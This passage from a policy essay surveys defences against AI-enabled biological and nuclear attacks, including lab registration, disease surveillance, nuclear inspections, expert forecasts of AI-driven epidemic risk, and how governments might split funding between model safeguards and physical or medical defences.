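In addition to the screening of orders for genetic material, separate rules cover dangerous organisms and toxins that laboratories already hold. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before handling any organism or toxin on an official list. The government inspects these laboratories and checks the backgrounds of people with access. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that no other federal law on laboratory safety and security has comparable penalties. Oversight of most other work is a mixture of guidance, funding conditions and self-regulation.

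If these controls fail, the next chance to limit the damage comes when people fall ill. Hospitals report unusual cases, public laboratories identify the cause, and some cities test sewage for traces of disease. Early warning matters because an epidemic can grow exponentially at first. If cases double every week, officials who discover an outbreak three weeks sooner might have to trace the contacts of 50 patients instead of 400.

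AI could also help defenders detect an attack. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) calls for the government to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and tracing the source of an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring and examines how that monitoring failed.

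Vaccines and treatments protect people even when nobody knows who released a disease or why, but they take time. Regulators authorized the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than earlier vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days. Masks and better ventilation can help in the meantime because they work against many airborne diseases. Hospitals also need spare beds, staff and supplies, which are expensive to maintain in years without an outbreak.

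### Guarding nuclear material

Operators keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium behind guards and barriers, and count them regularly to detect any loss. An international convention obliges its members to protect nuclear material in storage, use and transport. The most reliable protection is to have less of it, because nobody can steal material from a site that no longer has any, however good AI models become. More than 30 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium, often by converting research reactors to fuel unsuitable for weapons.

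Guards can protect nuclear material from thieves, but not from a government that wants a bomb, because the government controls the guards, so inspections are meant to address that case. Countries without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the records. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the agency developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information in countries that accept it.

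Inspectors can warn other governments about a weapons program, but they can't force a government to stop it. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty days later and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Other governments had more than three years' warning but failed to agree on a response that worked, a problem that better measurements would not have fixed.

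Export controls slow a government that tries to build its own plants. Companies need a licence to sell sensitive nuclear equipment abroad, so officials can ask who the buyer is and what the equipment is for. The main supplier countries began coordinating their rules after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A language model may help a buyer write a more convincing application, but officials still decide whether to grant the licence.

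### Lone attackers and states

Individuals and small groups usually have to buy or steal what a government can make for itself, so policies to stop them rely mainly on denial, which means making an attack likely to fail. A refused order, a locked storeroom or a failed identity check may end the project, and every extra attempt gives the police another chance to notice. The threat of punishment is less reliable because some attackers expect to die and others never to be found.

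A state can employ its own experts and build its own laboratories, so refusing to sell it something may only delay it. But its leaders can be deterred because they have territory, an economy and their own power to lose. Deterrence means convincing them that an attack would bring a response worse than anything they could gain. For biological weapons, this depends on attribution, which means establishing where a disease came from and who released it, because nobody can credibly threaten an unknown attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote a chapter to attribution for this reason.

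Inspection is also suited to state weapons programmes, because a large programme needs buildings, staff and budgets for years. It works much better for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. A uranium plant is large and distinctive, while vaccine and weapons laboratories can use much the same equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the IAEA, so governments have to rely more on intelligence and the threat of consequences.

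States and terrorists also have different histories with biological weapons. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme, but judges large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Terrorists and lone individuals have attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the work is difficult. If AI makes it easier, denial will have to compensate, since the drawbacks that restrain states may not deter someone who wants indiscriminate harm.

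The line between the two kinds of attacker isn't always clear, because a government can support a small group or employ a scientist who acts alone. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has required every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. Governments are therefore responsible for denying these weapons to people on their territory, as well as for not using them.

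Preparedness can discourage an attack and reduce its harm. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that proposes nine measures and treats good public health as a form of deterrence. An attack that doctors can quickly contain is less useful to a government seeking a military advantage. The deterrence argument is weaker for an attacker who would be satisfied with panic and a few deaths, but treatment would still save patients.

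### What forecasters expect

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey on how much AI and these defences might change the risk. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first in general and then under various assumptions about AI.

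| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The baseline is close to an estimate of the risk without AI, though strictly it is what experts expected before assuming any particular new AI ability. The last two rows, which are the most relevant to policy, suggest that the defences would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

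The 0.4% estimate assumes much stronger defences than those that exist. Respondents had to suppose that governments required developers to keep the weights of leading models private, that companies protected those models against jailbreaks, and that major economies made DNA companies screen customers and orders. By late 2026 developers were still publishing the weights of strong models, and Congress hadn't passed a screening law.

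No one can check such forecasts directly, because a year without an epidemic of this kind would barely help distinguish a low risk from a higher one. The chance of such a year in 2028 is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Researchers can only test the same forecasters, or similar ones, on questions whose answers can be checked.

The forecasts did poorly on those tests, with errors in both directions. Most participants expected that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts in the later survey by Parry and colleagues expected models to help novices in the Active Site laboratory trial far more than they did. Biologists seem to have underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner.

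Parry and colleagues' survey also updates the earlier study's forecast. Its 77 respondents estimated the risk in 2028 of a man-made outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Before they saw the trial's results, their median was again 0.3%, even though o3 had by then met the condition that the earlier forecasters expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the earlier forecasters overestimated how much an AI's exam performance would affect the risk.

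After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The respondents said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without.

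The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial, so some of the agreement may be imitation. The survey also counted laboratory accidents as man-made outbreaks, and checks on terrorists would do little to prevent those accidents.

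The estimates are most useful as a record of what informed people believe and what would change their minds. Both surveys support the view that the risk is small in any one year and would rise if novices became more capable, but neither can justify a budget that depends on whether that risk is 0.2% or 1.5%.

### Where the money should go

Some specialists would rather spend money on physical barriers and medicine than on model safeguards. These defences work the same way whether an attacker learned from a hosted model, an open-weight one or a textbook. Many are also useful without an attack, since preparing a hospital for a deliberate epidemic also prepares it for a natural one. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls the biodefence policy it recommends high-return and low-cost.

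The potential benefit is large even if the forecasts are rough. Taken literally, a fall in annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% of 100,000 deaths), and more if some epidemics killed millions. But this estimate is for model safeguards and screening combined, so we can't use it to decide which of them to fund.

The main objection is that the barriers are incomplete and slow to build. A company can tighten a model's safeguards in days or weeks, but the United States took about two decades to get from the first screening software to a national policy with penalties. That policy will take another 340 days to phase in, which is longer than open-weight models usually need to catch up with hosted ones. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026,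 *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Defenders also have to succeed nearly every time. In work summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, RAND concludes that biology currently favours the attacker, partly because a single pathogen that got through could cause a global catastrophe.

Public defences also depend on steady funding, which they rarely get. In 2026, the Trump administration was reviving biosecurity work years after cutting the departments responsible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The new screening policy gives NIST much to do in little time but does not guarantee the money. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts the funding is secure. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins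 University thinks screening is necessary but wants more spent on vaccines and preparing hospitals.

AI safeguards and physical or medical defences only partly compete for money, because their funding comes from different places. AI companies pay for their own classifiers, and if Anthropic switched its classifiers off, the savings wouldn't fund a vaccine factory. Governments do have to choose how to divide their own budgets and staff. They have good reason to put most of that money into physical and medical defences, since no AI company will maintain disease surveillance or guard plutonium for them. They also have good reason to require the companies to keep paying for safeguards.

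The two kinds of protection also fail for different reasons, so combining them is stronger than putting two filters inside the same model. A phrase that gets past a chatbot's safeguards does not affect a DNA manufacturer, who never sees the conversation.

For nuclear weapons, the clear priority is controlling the fissile material. Biological weapons have no single ingredient that is as scarce and as easy to count. Until screening is routine and vaccines arrive much faster, safeguards on the strongest models are justified despite their drawbacks, even if they only delay some attackers by a few months.
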